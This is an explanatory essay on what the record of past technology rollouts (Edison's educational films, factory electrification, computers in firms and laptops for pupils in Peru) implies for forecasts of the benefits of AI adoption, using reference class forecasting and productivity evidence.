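# What past technology rollouts imply for forecasts of the benefits of AI adoption

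## Base rates and how to score a technology rollout

A technology rollout is the spread of a technology, planned or unplanned, through a firm, a school system, a profession or a country. Most rollouts come with benefit claims, which are forecasts that adoption will improve a stated outcome for stated people by a stated date. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has drawn many such claims since 2022. A vendor promises that staff will do more work, or an early study finds that people finish a writing task much faster, and a budget holder then has to decide how much of that gain will show up in wages, health or learning. There is little direct evidence on those outcomes so far, because they take years to respond and more years to measure.

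Forecasters can still look at how similar claims about earlier technologies turned out. Electric motors, computers, school laptops, free online courses, electronic health records, software that reads mammograms, mobile phones and social media all spread widely amid promises of large gains, and researchers have since measured much of their effect. Generative AI may differ from all of them, but their record provides a first estimate, which forecasters can then adjust up or down based on the details of the AI case.

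Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces one such claim to a November 1922 interview with *McClure's* magazine, in which Edison said that the motion picture was "destined to revolutionize our educational system" and would largely replace textbooks within a few years. He estimated that schoolbooks were about two per cent efficient and that film could reach a hundred per cent. Edison knew the technology as well as anyone, but he often made such predictions while promoting his own film projector, the Home Kinetoscope.

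Thomas Edison repeatedly changed his forecast of when film would transform schools. In 1913 he said the school system would change completely within ten years. In May 1922 he told *Photoplay* that the educational picture would come "about ten years from now, maybe". The Educational Screen, a magazine about film in teaching, welcomed this as more moderate than his earlier talk about replacing textbooks, which it called a "pompous absurdity". By November he had shortened the forecast to a few years. In February 1925 he conceded that entertainment had won so far and that educators had "failed to respond", but he predicted that textbooks would be replaced in another ten years.

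Edison's reasoning is sounder in one part of the *Photoplay* interview, where he estimated how quickly one invention would be adopted from how long others had taken. He recalled that the electric light had taken about half a dozen years to introduce, and that eight years went by before people took the typewriter seriously. But the comparison covered only adoption and had no bearing on whether pupils would learn more.

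### Judging a case by its class

An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class, a term that *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) credits to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes base-rate data from case data, which describe the particular case. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the case data are the author, style and plot, and the base-rate data are the sales of other novels. People rely on case data even when those data are scanty and unreliable, which leads to planning errors. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and a planner who works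 through the steps tends to miss this. The planner can account for that risk by checking how long similar buildings usually take.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also ranked the present team slightly below average, though his own guess had been among the optimistic ones. The book took eight years, more than three times the longest estimate. Kahneman calls the close match between this result and the record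 of similar teams a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class of similar projects shows roughly where the answer lies. The Education Ministry had meanwhile lost interest, and nobody ever used the book, a possibility that neither forecast had covered.

Kahneman and Tversky later named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view, and Kahneman took the distinction to executives in a 2003 article with Dan Lovallo. The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned it into a procedure, reference class forecasting, with three steps:

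1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The forecaster then adjusts the planner's guess toward the class average, and adjusts it further when such guesses have predicted poorly. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) applies the same habit to AI forecasting agents, with instructions to anchor on a base rate before turning to specifics.

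Forecasts can be too high because the forecaster is honestly optimistic or because someone inflated them on purpose. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected that Lovallo and Kahneman underrated the second cause, the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A forecaster who works from the record of similar claims does not have to decide whether Edison, for example, believed his own, because the record is the same either way.

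When Kahneman and Tversky proposed their corrections in 1977, they warned that no one had evaluated them systematically. The evidence since then is favourable but mixed. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun on large British projects fell from 38% to 5% after the government made reference class forecasting mandatory in 2003. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the earlier figure comes from a Treasury review. Part of the fall is also arithmetic, because the method raises the budget and a larger budget is harder to exceed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found a generally positive response with important caveats. Some critics attribute overruns more to complexity and ordinary error than to bias, and object that a correction based on past results doesn't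 explain their causes. The review also describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worth building. A forecaster who discounts every AI claim similarly risks dismissing some that are sound.

Most of this work concerns costs. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) has the largest collection of data on benefits, covering 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Actual benefits averaged 0.94 of the forecast. Rail lines delivered 34% less than promised and rapid bus lines 58% less, while roads, bridges, buildings and power plants came close to their forecasts. The correction therefore depends heavily on the reference class: a forecaster who uses all the projects would cut a promised benefit by 6%, and one who uses only rail would cut it by a third. The benefit samples are small for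 most project types, and the figures probably overstate performance because badly run projects release less data. Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* cites a much lower figure from Flyvbjerg, that 0.5% of projects deliver their promised benefits, but this counts only projects that also met their budget and deadline, so it doesn't measure how often projects deliver their benefits overall.

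In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society are largely about the history of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find when the technology is new, as AI is. Kahneman and Tversky's partial answer was to compare unlike technologies by the percentage they ran over budget instead of by their development costs, because overruns reflect how realistic the planning was. School laptops and mammogram readers can be put in one class the same way. Their gains have no common unit, but for both we can measure how much of the promised gain came and how long it took.

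### Access, use, task and outcome

Claims about a technology's benefits tend to conflate four things. Suppose a hospital buys an AI note-writing tool for 1,000 doctors. All of them have *access* on the first day, and 400 *use* it every week. If it saves them five minutes a note, that is an *effect on a task*. Better care for patients or an earlier end to the doctors' workday would be an *effect on an outcome people care about*. The first three measurements can't establish that last effect, because doctors may spend the saved minutes on longer notes or extra appointments.

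Effects usually shrink along this chain because more outside influences affect each later link. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, gives the example of coaching for teachers, which improves their teaching practice by 0.47 standard deviations and their pupils' achievement by only 0.18. Studies of high-performing charter schools in Boston, which admit pupils by lottery, show large gains in test scores, more moderate ones in college entry and limited ones in college completion. The rail figures above count passengers in roughly the first year of service, so they measure use, which comes well before outcomes in the chain.

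### The measures and the study designs

An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. The calculation is simple:

effect size = (mean of the treated group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ SD

Expressing effects in standard deviations (SD) makes results comparable across tests with different scales. For example, an effect of 0.23 SD, which Kraft cites for intensive maths tutoring in Chicago, moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th.

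Education has enough trials to provide base rates in standard deviations (SD). Many researchers still use a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who in the 1960s classed 0.2 SD as small and 0.8 SD as large, based on laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Field trials rarely find effects close to 0.8 SD. Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD in high-income countries and proposed new cut-offs, which the Center for Global Development, a research institute, gives as below 0.05 SD for a small effect and above 0.20 SD for a large one. Kraft (2023) reports in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* that 36% of effects from randomized trials are below 0.05 SD.

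Smaller studies also tend to find larger effects. Evans and Yuan's *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2020) found the same median effect on learning, 0.10 SD, in poorer countries, but the median was 0.23 SD in the smallest quarter of trials and 0.06 SD in the largest. Evans and Yuan suspect that pilots are easier to run well than full programmes, and they cannot rule out that small studies with unremarkable results stay unpublished. In an extreme case, Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 that three or four weeks of tutoring raised scores by 2.0 SD on tests of the very topic the tutors had taught. Later trials of daily tutoring over a whole school year, scored on standardized maths tests, found effects 8 to 20 times smaller. Early AI results from short trials and tests closely matched to what was taught deserve the same suspicion.

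Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work better, and also when their employer gives them more equipment.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, including capital as well as labour. If a firm buys computers and gets just enough extra output to cover their cost, its labour productivity rises but its TFP is unchanged.

In a randomized trial, a lottery determines who gets the technology. The groups then don't differ systematically in any other way, so any later gap beyond what chance would produce is the technology's effect.

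When a rollout wasn't randomized, researchers often use a staggered-rollout comparison. They compare the change in outcomes at hospitals or districts that got the technology years before others with the change over the same period at those still waiting for it. This assumes that outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology. The assumption fails if, say, the best-run hospitals bought it first and were already improving faster.

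### The scoring

Every case gets the same five entries. The dated promise records who claimed what, for whom and by when. Speed of adoption records how fast access and use spread. The evidence lag is the number of years between wide adoption and the first result able to show whether the benefit came, and the benefit lag is the number of years between wide adoption and the benefit itself. These can come far apart. A good trial may show after three years that a benefit is absent, which gives an evidence lag of three years and no benefit lag at all, and a real benefit may go unseen for a decade for want of data. The last entry is a verdict:

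- *Arrived as promised*: the people named got roughly the gain stated, by roughly the date given.
- *Arrived late or smaller*: the gain is real but missed the date or the size.
- *Arrived only under certain conditions*: it appeared where, for instance, training or reorganisation came with the technology, and was missing elsewhere.
- *Did not arrive*: studies able to detect the promised gain found nothing of practical size, or the predicted change plainly failed to happen.
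- *Cannot be told*: the promise was too vague to test, or no study could have detected the gain.

Each verdict applies to a specific promise, so one technology can receive several. Edison's forecast that film would largely replace textbooks within a few years was wrong. His promise of hundred-per-cent efficiency can't be scored because he never clearly defined it. The closest he came, in *Photoplay*, was to describe a film that its makers recut until the whole audience understood every part. That tests the film but doesn't measure what pupils know a year later.

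The following sections cover seven rollouts, each with a recorded promise, wide adoption and good-quality later evidence. They are not a random sample of technologies, and these selection criteria may bias the rates calculated from them. Edison's classroom films are excluded because schools had not widely adopted them by the end of the few years he had predicted, so neither lag has a starting date.

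## Electric motors and computers in firms

Economists compare AI with electric motors and computers more often than with any other past rollout, and some forecasts of AI's effect on growth base their timing on these two cases. Both are general-purpose technologies: they spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions. Firms bought motors and computers years before the productivity statistics showed much gain.

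### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

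Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and efficient motors of more than one horsepower went on sale two years later. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. The mill benefited because it could draw its power from a dam upriver.

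In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. A manager could stop one department while the others kept working, and a breakdown affected only one group. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

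The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts were removed. It usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor serving the whole group. The return came from changes that removing the shafts made possible. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth, and there was room for overhead cranes and skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

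Sellers of electric motors had at first promised lower coal bills. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that many factories had bought motors because the company "engaged to save from 20 to 60 percent of their coal bills", and that the buyers then found other savings nobody had promised them. By 1901 the claims were about output. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University and a founder of Crocker-Wheeler, summarised reports from manufacturers and said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures came from satisfied adopters speaking at engineering meetings, and Crocker had a financial interest in selling motors.

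### The slow spread and the surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how the electric share of factory power in the United States grew and how manufacturing productivity changed over the same period. Both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
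| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, yet output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next ten years it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades and then rose by half.

Part of the explanation is that most of the motors installed before 1919 were probably still turning shafts. Nobody collected statistics on how factories distributed their power, so Devine infers the timing of unit drive from other evidence. Engineers were still debating group and unit drive in the 1920s, and a General Electric engineer defended group drive for many uses as late as 1926. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described built-in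 motors as a trend. Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. Factories bought the current for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes much of the delay in electrification to the cost of replacing steam-powered factories that were old-fashioned but still serviceable. Firms could design new factories around unit drive from the start, and the investment boom of the 1920s produced many of them.

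Economists call this spending complementary investment. It covers the training, reorganisation and new processes that a technology needs before it becomes profitable. Some sellers saw this need early. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and provided engineering and installation for free, because a factory gained little from just replacing its engine with a motor.

David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, and by slightly less than 2% a year from then until 1937. TFP grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if a technology they all used caused the acceleration.

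Other changes happened at the same time. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Ford had also been open about how its assembly line worked, and other firms copied it. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and this new labour market.

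Evidence from other countries supports the view that electrification raised productivity growth. In Britain, manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan, it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2% in the 1930s. By 1930 Japan was further along in electrifying its factories than the United States, although it relied entirely on borrowed technology. A country that adopts a mature technology can skip much of the trial and error, so the American lag may be close to the longest of any country.

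### What electrification did for a single factory

For a long time no one could check these national figures against individual factories, because the original census returns for the period no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses the factory reports that North Carolina's labour department published each year. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that time the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

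Electrified mills had total factor productivity (TFP) about 12% higher than other mills, but better-run mills may have electrified first. Damron therefore compared mills that electrified at different times, and estimated that electrification raised labour productivity by 10% and TFP by 9%. These gains are a third to a half of what Crocker reported in 1901.

Extra machinery and power explain little of the gain, since TFP already accounts for them. Damron found no sign that the mills ran more night shifts or switched to better cloth, and concludes that they must have rearranged their machines. This is an inference, because the reports do not describe factory layouts, but it fits two other results. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. In other industries, long-established plants gained less than a comparison of all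 plants would suggest.

Workers shared the gain unevenly. Electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men in a mill by about 4.5% and the best-paid women by about 3.5%, but left the lowest wages unchanged. In other industries, where the reports give total wage bills, electrified factories paid higher average wages, but wages made up a smaller share of their output.

The mill results also raise doubt about how much electrification contributed to productivity growth in the 1920s. Damron cites earlier studies that credit it with a quarter to a half of manufacturing's TFP growth between 1919 and 1929. TFP rose by about two-thirds in those years, so electrification's contribution would be a gain of roughly 15 to 30%. But the electric share of factory power rose by only 25 percentage points during the decade. If a full conversion raised productivity by 10%, the new conversions raised the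 sector's productivity by about 2.5%. The rest must have come from new factories that gained far more than a typical cotton mill, from plants that had bought motors earlier and reorganised later, or from changes that had little to do with electricity. The evidence does not show how much each contributed, so a forecaster should be wary of treating the whole surge as the return on electric motors.

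### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman on the future of American manufacturing for *The New York Times Book Review*. Cohen and Zysman thought that new technology was transforming production. Solow pointed out that what everyone saw as a technological revolution had been accompanied by "a slowing-down of productivity growth, not by a step up". He wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

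Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew at about half that rate until the mid-1990s, while firms were buying computers in large numbers. An article in The New York Review of Books in the late 1990s reported that about 40% of businesses in one sample had invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80% two decades later. One American worker in four used a computer in mid-1987, and about one in two by the time of the article. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers' share of real business investment in equipment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996.

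Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) offered the history of electrification as an answer to Solow. David argued that the statistics of 1900 showed just as little effect from electric motors, because factories had not yet reorganised around them. On this view, the computer was following the same path and its gains were still to come.

The gains came a few years later. American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before slowing (Frey 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*). Economists usually date the burst from 1995 to 2004. Daly (2026), who was starting out at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in the mid-1990s and is now its president, recalls in *The AI Moment?* that the figures arriving during 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration. Only later revisions revealed that it had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan,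 who chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they did not fit the boom in computer investment or what executives were telling him. He argued in 1996 that computers would bring sustained productivity growth.

### Making computers and using them

Economists use growth accounting to trace the surge to its sources. They work out how much of the growth in output per hour came from workers having more equipment and how much from a more skilled workforce. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Computers contribute through both equipment and TFP. When an insurance company buys computers, any extra output up to their cost counts as a return on capital. When a chip maker gets far more computing power out of the same labour and materials, the improvement counts as TFP growth in the computer industry.

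Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much information technology contributed to faster US productivity growth in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Output per hour grew about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. They attributed a little under half of that rise to firms using more information technology and about a quarter to more efficient production of computers and chips, for a total of about two-thirds. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also found large contributions from both in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), but they saw little evidence that the industries using computers had become more efficient beyond the return on the machines they bought.

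This distinction matters for forecasts based on computers because part of the surge came from one industry rapidly improving its own product, while much of the rest was a return on equipment that firms had bought. Growth accounting also assumes that computers earned a normal return and calculates their contribution from that assumption, so it can't show that they were profitable for any particular firm.

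In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in each firm's computer stock with changes in its productivity over periods of different lengths. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the later gains to reorganisation and other investments that firms make alongside computers. However, the firms chose how much to spend on computers, so good management could have raised both computer spending and productivity over seven years.

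### Why the gains took so long

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1999) reviewed the common explanations for Solow's puzzle. One is that computers were not yet "everywhere" in 1987, because they were still a small share of the nation's capital. Many firms had a computer in the late 1970s, but very little of their work depended on it. David and Wright cite estimates by Jorgenson and Stiroh that computers supplied only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and almost 14% in 1990.

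An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers earn 1% of national income and their stock grows by 20% in a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is hard to detect among the other influences on growth. The small stock of computers is therefore a good explanation of why Solow saw no effect from them in 1987. It explains the early 1990s less well, because the stock was much larger by then and growth was still slow.

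Another possibility is that the gains came on time and statisticians missed them. David and Wright give the example of airlines that used computers to take bookings around the clock, a convenience that did not appear in measured output. But statisticians have always missed such improvements, including the change from gas lamps to electric light. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when the slowdown began and then eased around 1995. The late data revisions that Daly describes hid the start of the surge for a year or two, far too short a time to explain a slowdown of two decades.

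There is better evidence for slow reorganisation. David and Wright describe how, in the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers displaced machines built for one office task, such as word processing, because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade. Personal computers also created new work, such as desktop publishing and presentation graphics, and large organisations often used them as terminals for their existing mainframes. Staff produced more documents, and better-looking ones, but their departments worked much as before. David and Wright compare this to group drive, where firms added motors without removing the shafts.

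Managers at the firms that Daly and her colleagues visited in the 1990s were redesigning how they produced goods and services around computers. Retailers and wholesalers were using inventory systems to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to run fewer empty lorries. Together with the rising returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found, these examples make reorganisation the most convincing explanation for the years after about 1990. However, Daly's examples come from conversations with businesses, and she notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices also helped the economy in that decade.

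Another explanation is that computers never delivered broad gains, and that a few industries produced most of the improvement. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with those that invested less. Outside the industries that make computers, they found little sign that the heavy investors had raised their productivity faster after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more quickly. A firm can raise its output per worker by closing its weakest plants, which is not the kind of gain that advocates of computers had promised.

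The study covers only manufacturing, so its findings don't apply to the gains from computers in retail, wholesale and transport, where many of the best-known successes occurred. Within manufacturing, it does show an important difference from electrification, which came with faster growth in almost every branch.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how complementary investment can also distort the statistics. National accounts record a firm's purchase of computers as investment. They mostly do not record the time its staff spend learning a new system, rewriting procedures or persuading customers to order online, even though this work builds an intangible asset (one with no physical form) that will earn money for years.

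Suppose a wholesaler has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in all. It buys an online ordering system, and for two years ten employees stop their normal work to redesign how the firm handles orders. This example leaves out the price of the software.

| Year | Staff on normal work | Staff on redesign | Recorded output | Unrecorded asset built | Recorded output per employee |
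|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | none | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 onward | 100 | 0 | $10.3m | none | $103,000 |

In the first year, recorded output falls by 10%, from $10 million to $9 million, while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The statistics leave out the new ordering process, worth $1 million, that ten employees are creating. If it were counted, output would still be $10 million.

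In the third year the ten employees return to their normal work, and the new process lets the firm produce an extra $300,000 a year. Measured productivity rises 14% from its low point, to 3% above where it started. The 3% rise in output per employee is real, but a statistician calculating TFP sees the same staff and recorded equipment producing more, and counts the extra output as a pure efficiency gain. It is actually a 15% annual return on an asset that cost the firm $2 million. Measured TFP is too low while the firm builds the asset and too high while the firm uses it. Plotted over time, the error first dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

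For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in a growth rate like this:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

Here *m* is the total value of the assets, recorded and unrecorded, that come with each dollar of recorded investment. Recorded investment is a share *s* of output and grows at rate *g*<sub>I</sub>, while the capital stock grows at rate *g*<sub>K</sub>. Suppose *m* is 10 for software, and software investment is 2% of output and grows three percentage points a year faster than the stock. Measured growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about half a percentage point a year. If investment later grows three points more slowly than the stock, measured growth is too high by the same amount. When the two grow at the same rate, there is no error, even if firms are still building much unrecorded capital.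 This is roughly the case for research and development, because firms have invested in it steadily for decades.

Estimating *m* is hard because the missing assets are by definition unrecorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for everything that will earn a firm money. An earlier study they cite found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value. They attribute most of the difference to training, procedures and other unrecorded assets. The $12 figure has a wide margin of error, and it could also be too high because successful firms buy more computers or because investors were too enthusiastic about technology. For software and hardware, they had no suitable data on individual firms, so they tried a range of values for *m*, with 10 as the main one.

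"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that US total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap. These estimates imply that official statistics missed a large amount of the intangible capital that firms built around computers.

However, the J-curve does not explain why growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% a year in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. The gap between corrected and official TFP widened from 11.3% to 15.9%, which adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth in the later period, and the correction also raises growth before 2004. In the 2018 draft, which used somewhat larger corrections, the slowdown was deeper in the adjusted data than in the official data. The slowdown extended beyond the United States.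 *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a talk on the same research, reported slower productivity growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

The J-curve is also of limited use in forecasting. Weak productivity figures are compatible with a technology that will raise productivity later, but they are equally compatible with one that won't, because a firm that wastes two years on a bad ordering system has the same first two rows in the table. To tell the cases apart, a forecaster needs evidence that the unrecorded spending is creating something of value, such as higher output at the firms that reorganised first.

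### Verdicts and lags

The length of the lag depends on when adoption counts as wide. If the threshold is about a quarter, adoption was wide for electric motors by 1909, when they supplied a quarter of the power driving factory machinery, and for computers by mid-1987, when a quarter of American workers used one.

| | Electric motors in factories | Computers in firms |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 20 to 60% off the coal bill (1890s); 20 to 30% more output (1901) | A revolution in production (1980s); sustained faster growth (1996) |
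| Speed of adoption | Under 5% of factory power in 1899, 78% in 1929 | 40% of businesses in 1977, over 80% by the late 1990s |
| Benefit lag | About 10 years, 1909 to 1919 | About 8 years, 1987 to 1995 |
| Evidence lag | About 50 years | About 13 years |
| Verdict | Arrived late or smaller | Arrived late or smaller |

The benefit lags are the least certain entries because they depend on the starting date. Counting from the first electric drive in 1883 would lengthen electricity's lag to 36 years, while counting from when motors supplied half of factory power would shorten it to almost nothing. Forecasters who quote a lag of several decades for general-purpose technologies are usually counting from the invention or the first commercial use, so their figure is little help in estimating how long a firm must wait for benefits once its competitors are already using the technology.

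Clear evidence of electricity's effect on productivity came in 1961, when John Kendrick's history of American productivity showed a break in productivity growth after the First World War. Factory-level evidence came only in 2025, with Damron's study. For computers, the evidence came from growth accounting in 2000. The lag was shorter for computers largely because governments by then published detailed productivity statistics, as they still do while firms adopt AI.

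The promise about coal bills was more accurate than the verdict in the table suggests, because typical savings of 20 to 25% fell just inside the promised range. However, coal savings had little to do with the value of electricity. Crocker's promise of more output described the real benefit better, but his figure was two to three times too high for the average cotton mill. For individual firms, the verdict *arrived only under certain conditions* fits both electric motors and computers, because the largest gains seem to have gone to firms that reorganised.

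Greenspan was right in 1996 that faster productivity growth had arrived, but it lasted only about a decade. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and that gain remained after growth slowed. Someone who had assumed in 1995 that the faster rate would continue for 20 years would have forecast a gain of about 35%. David and Wright, writing just before the slowdown, had warned against such extrapolation. They thought the history of electricity could explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity, but not how large the eventual gains would be or how long they would last.

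## A laptop for every pupil

Schools bought computers over the same decades as firms. From the early 2000s some governments went further and gave every pupil a laptop, known as one-to-one computing. Supporters expected pupils to learn more, because software could adjust lessons to each child and the internet could supply material that a school lacked. Researchers can check this more directly than the effect of computers on firms, because many school systems test their pupils regularly. In Peru they could also use a lottery that the government held to choose which rural schools would get laptops.

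### One Laptop per Child

In January 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, the founding chairman of the MIT Media Lab, announced a plan for a $100 laptop for the world's poorest children. He and his colleagues created a non-profit, One Laptop per Child, to design the machine and supply it to education ministries. That November, the MIT News article *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society* described the laptop as a way to "dramatically enhance" primary and secondary schooling worldwide.

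In a 2005 lecture at the Carnegie Council, Negroponte spoke of making as many as 200 million laptops in the second year, enough for a fifth of the world's children. At the time, all manufacturers together made just under 50 million laptops a year. A government that spread the price over five years would pay about $20 per child per year, which Negroponte thought affordable because even the poorest countries spent about $200 a year on each child's schooling.

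The plan's theory of learning came from Negroponte's colleague Seymour Papert, who believed that children learn how to learn by programming a computer. Negroponte wanted teachers' support but did not consider them "the major agents of change". As proof that laptops helped pupils, he cited Maine, which had been giving them out since 2002. He reported that truancy there had fallen almost to zero and that pupils were sending their teachers a great deal of email, but he gave no figures on what the pupils had learned.

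The laptops arrived late and in much smaller numbers than planned. According to *One Laptop Per Child* (2009), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, manufacturing began only in December 2007 and reached 370,500 machines by the third quarter of 2008. Each cost about $199, before training and repairs. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria had each committed early to a million laptops, but all three commitments fell through. The article attributes much of the shortfall to work the organisation had left to governments, such as training teachers, maintaining the machines and paying for software in local languages. It also credits the project with pushing computer makers to develop small, cheap laptops, 10 million of which were sold in 2008.

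The programme eventually reached about 40 countries. Latin America received 82% of the laptops, including 902,000 in Peru and 585,000 in Uruguay.

### The lottery in Peru

Peru began its programme in 2008 in its poorest districts. For the evaluation, a lottery assigned 567 of 956 small rural primary schools to receive laptops and the other 389 to a control group. Two studies have used separate samples of these schools.

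The earlier study, *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017), covered 318 schools after 15 months. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home. The study found no effect on test scores in maths or language, and only inconclusive signs of better general cognitive skills. A first version of the paper, released in 2012, noted that many countries were "aggressively implementing" the programme without evidence of its effects. By then the government had decided to give laptops to the control schools too, so researchers could not follow the sample as an experiment for much longer.

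*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 531 schools that were not in the first study. Of these, 296 had won laptops in the lottery and 235 had not. It compared the national exam scores of each year's second-graders from 2009 to 2016, and used school records to follow pupils' progress up to 2019.

Scores did not improve in maths or reading, and there was no sign of a gain building over the years. When the researchers pooled all the years, they could rule out with 95% confidence gains larger than 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading. Even the larger figure is half the 0.10 SD median for education trials. Second-graders had used the laptops for two years at most, but pupils followed to the eighth grade scored no better either. They were also no more likely to enrol in university.

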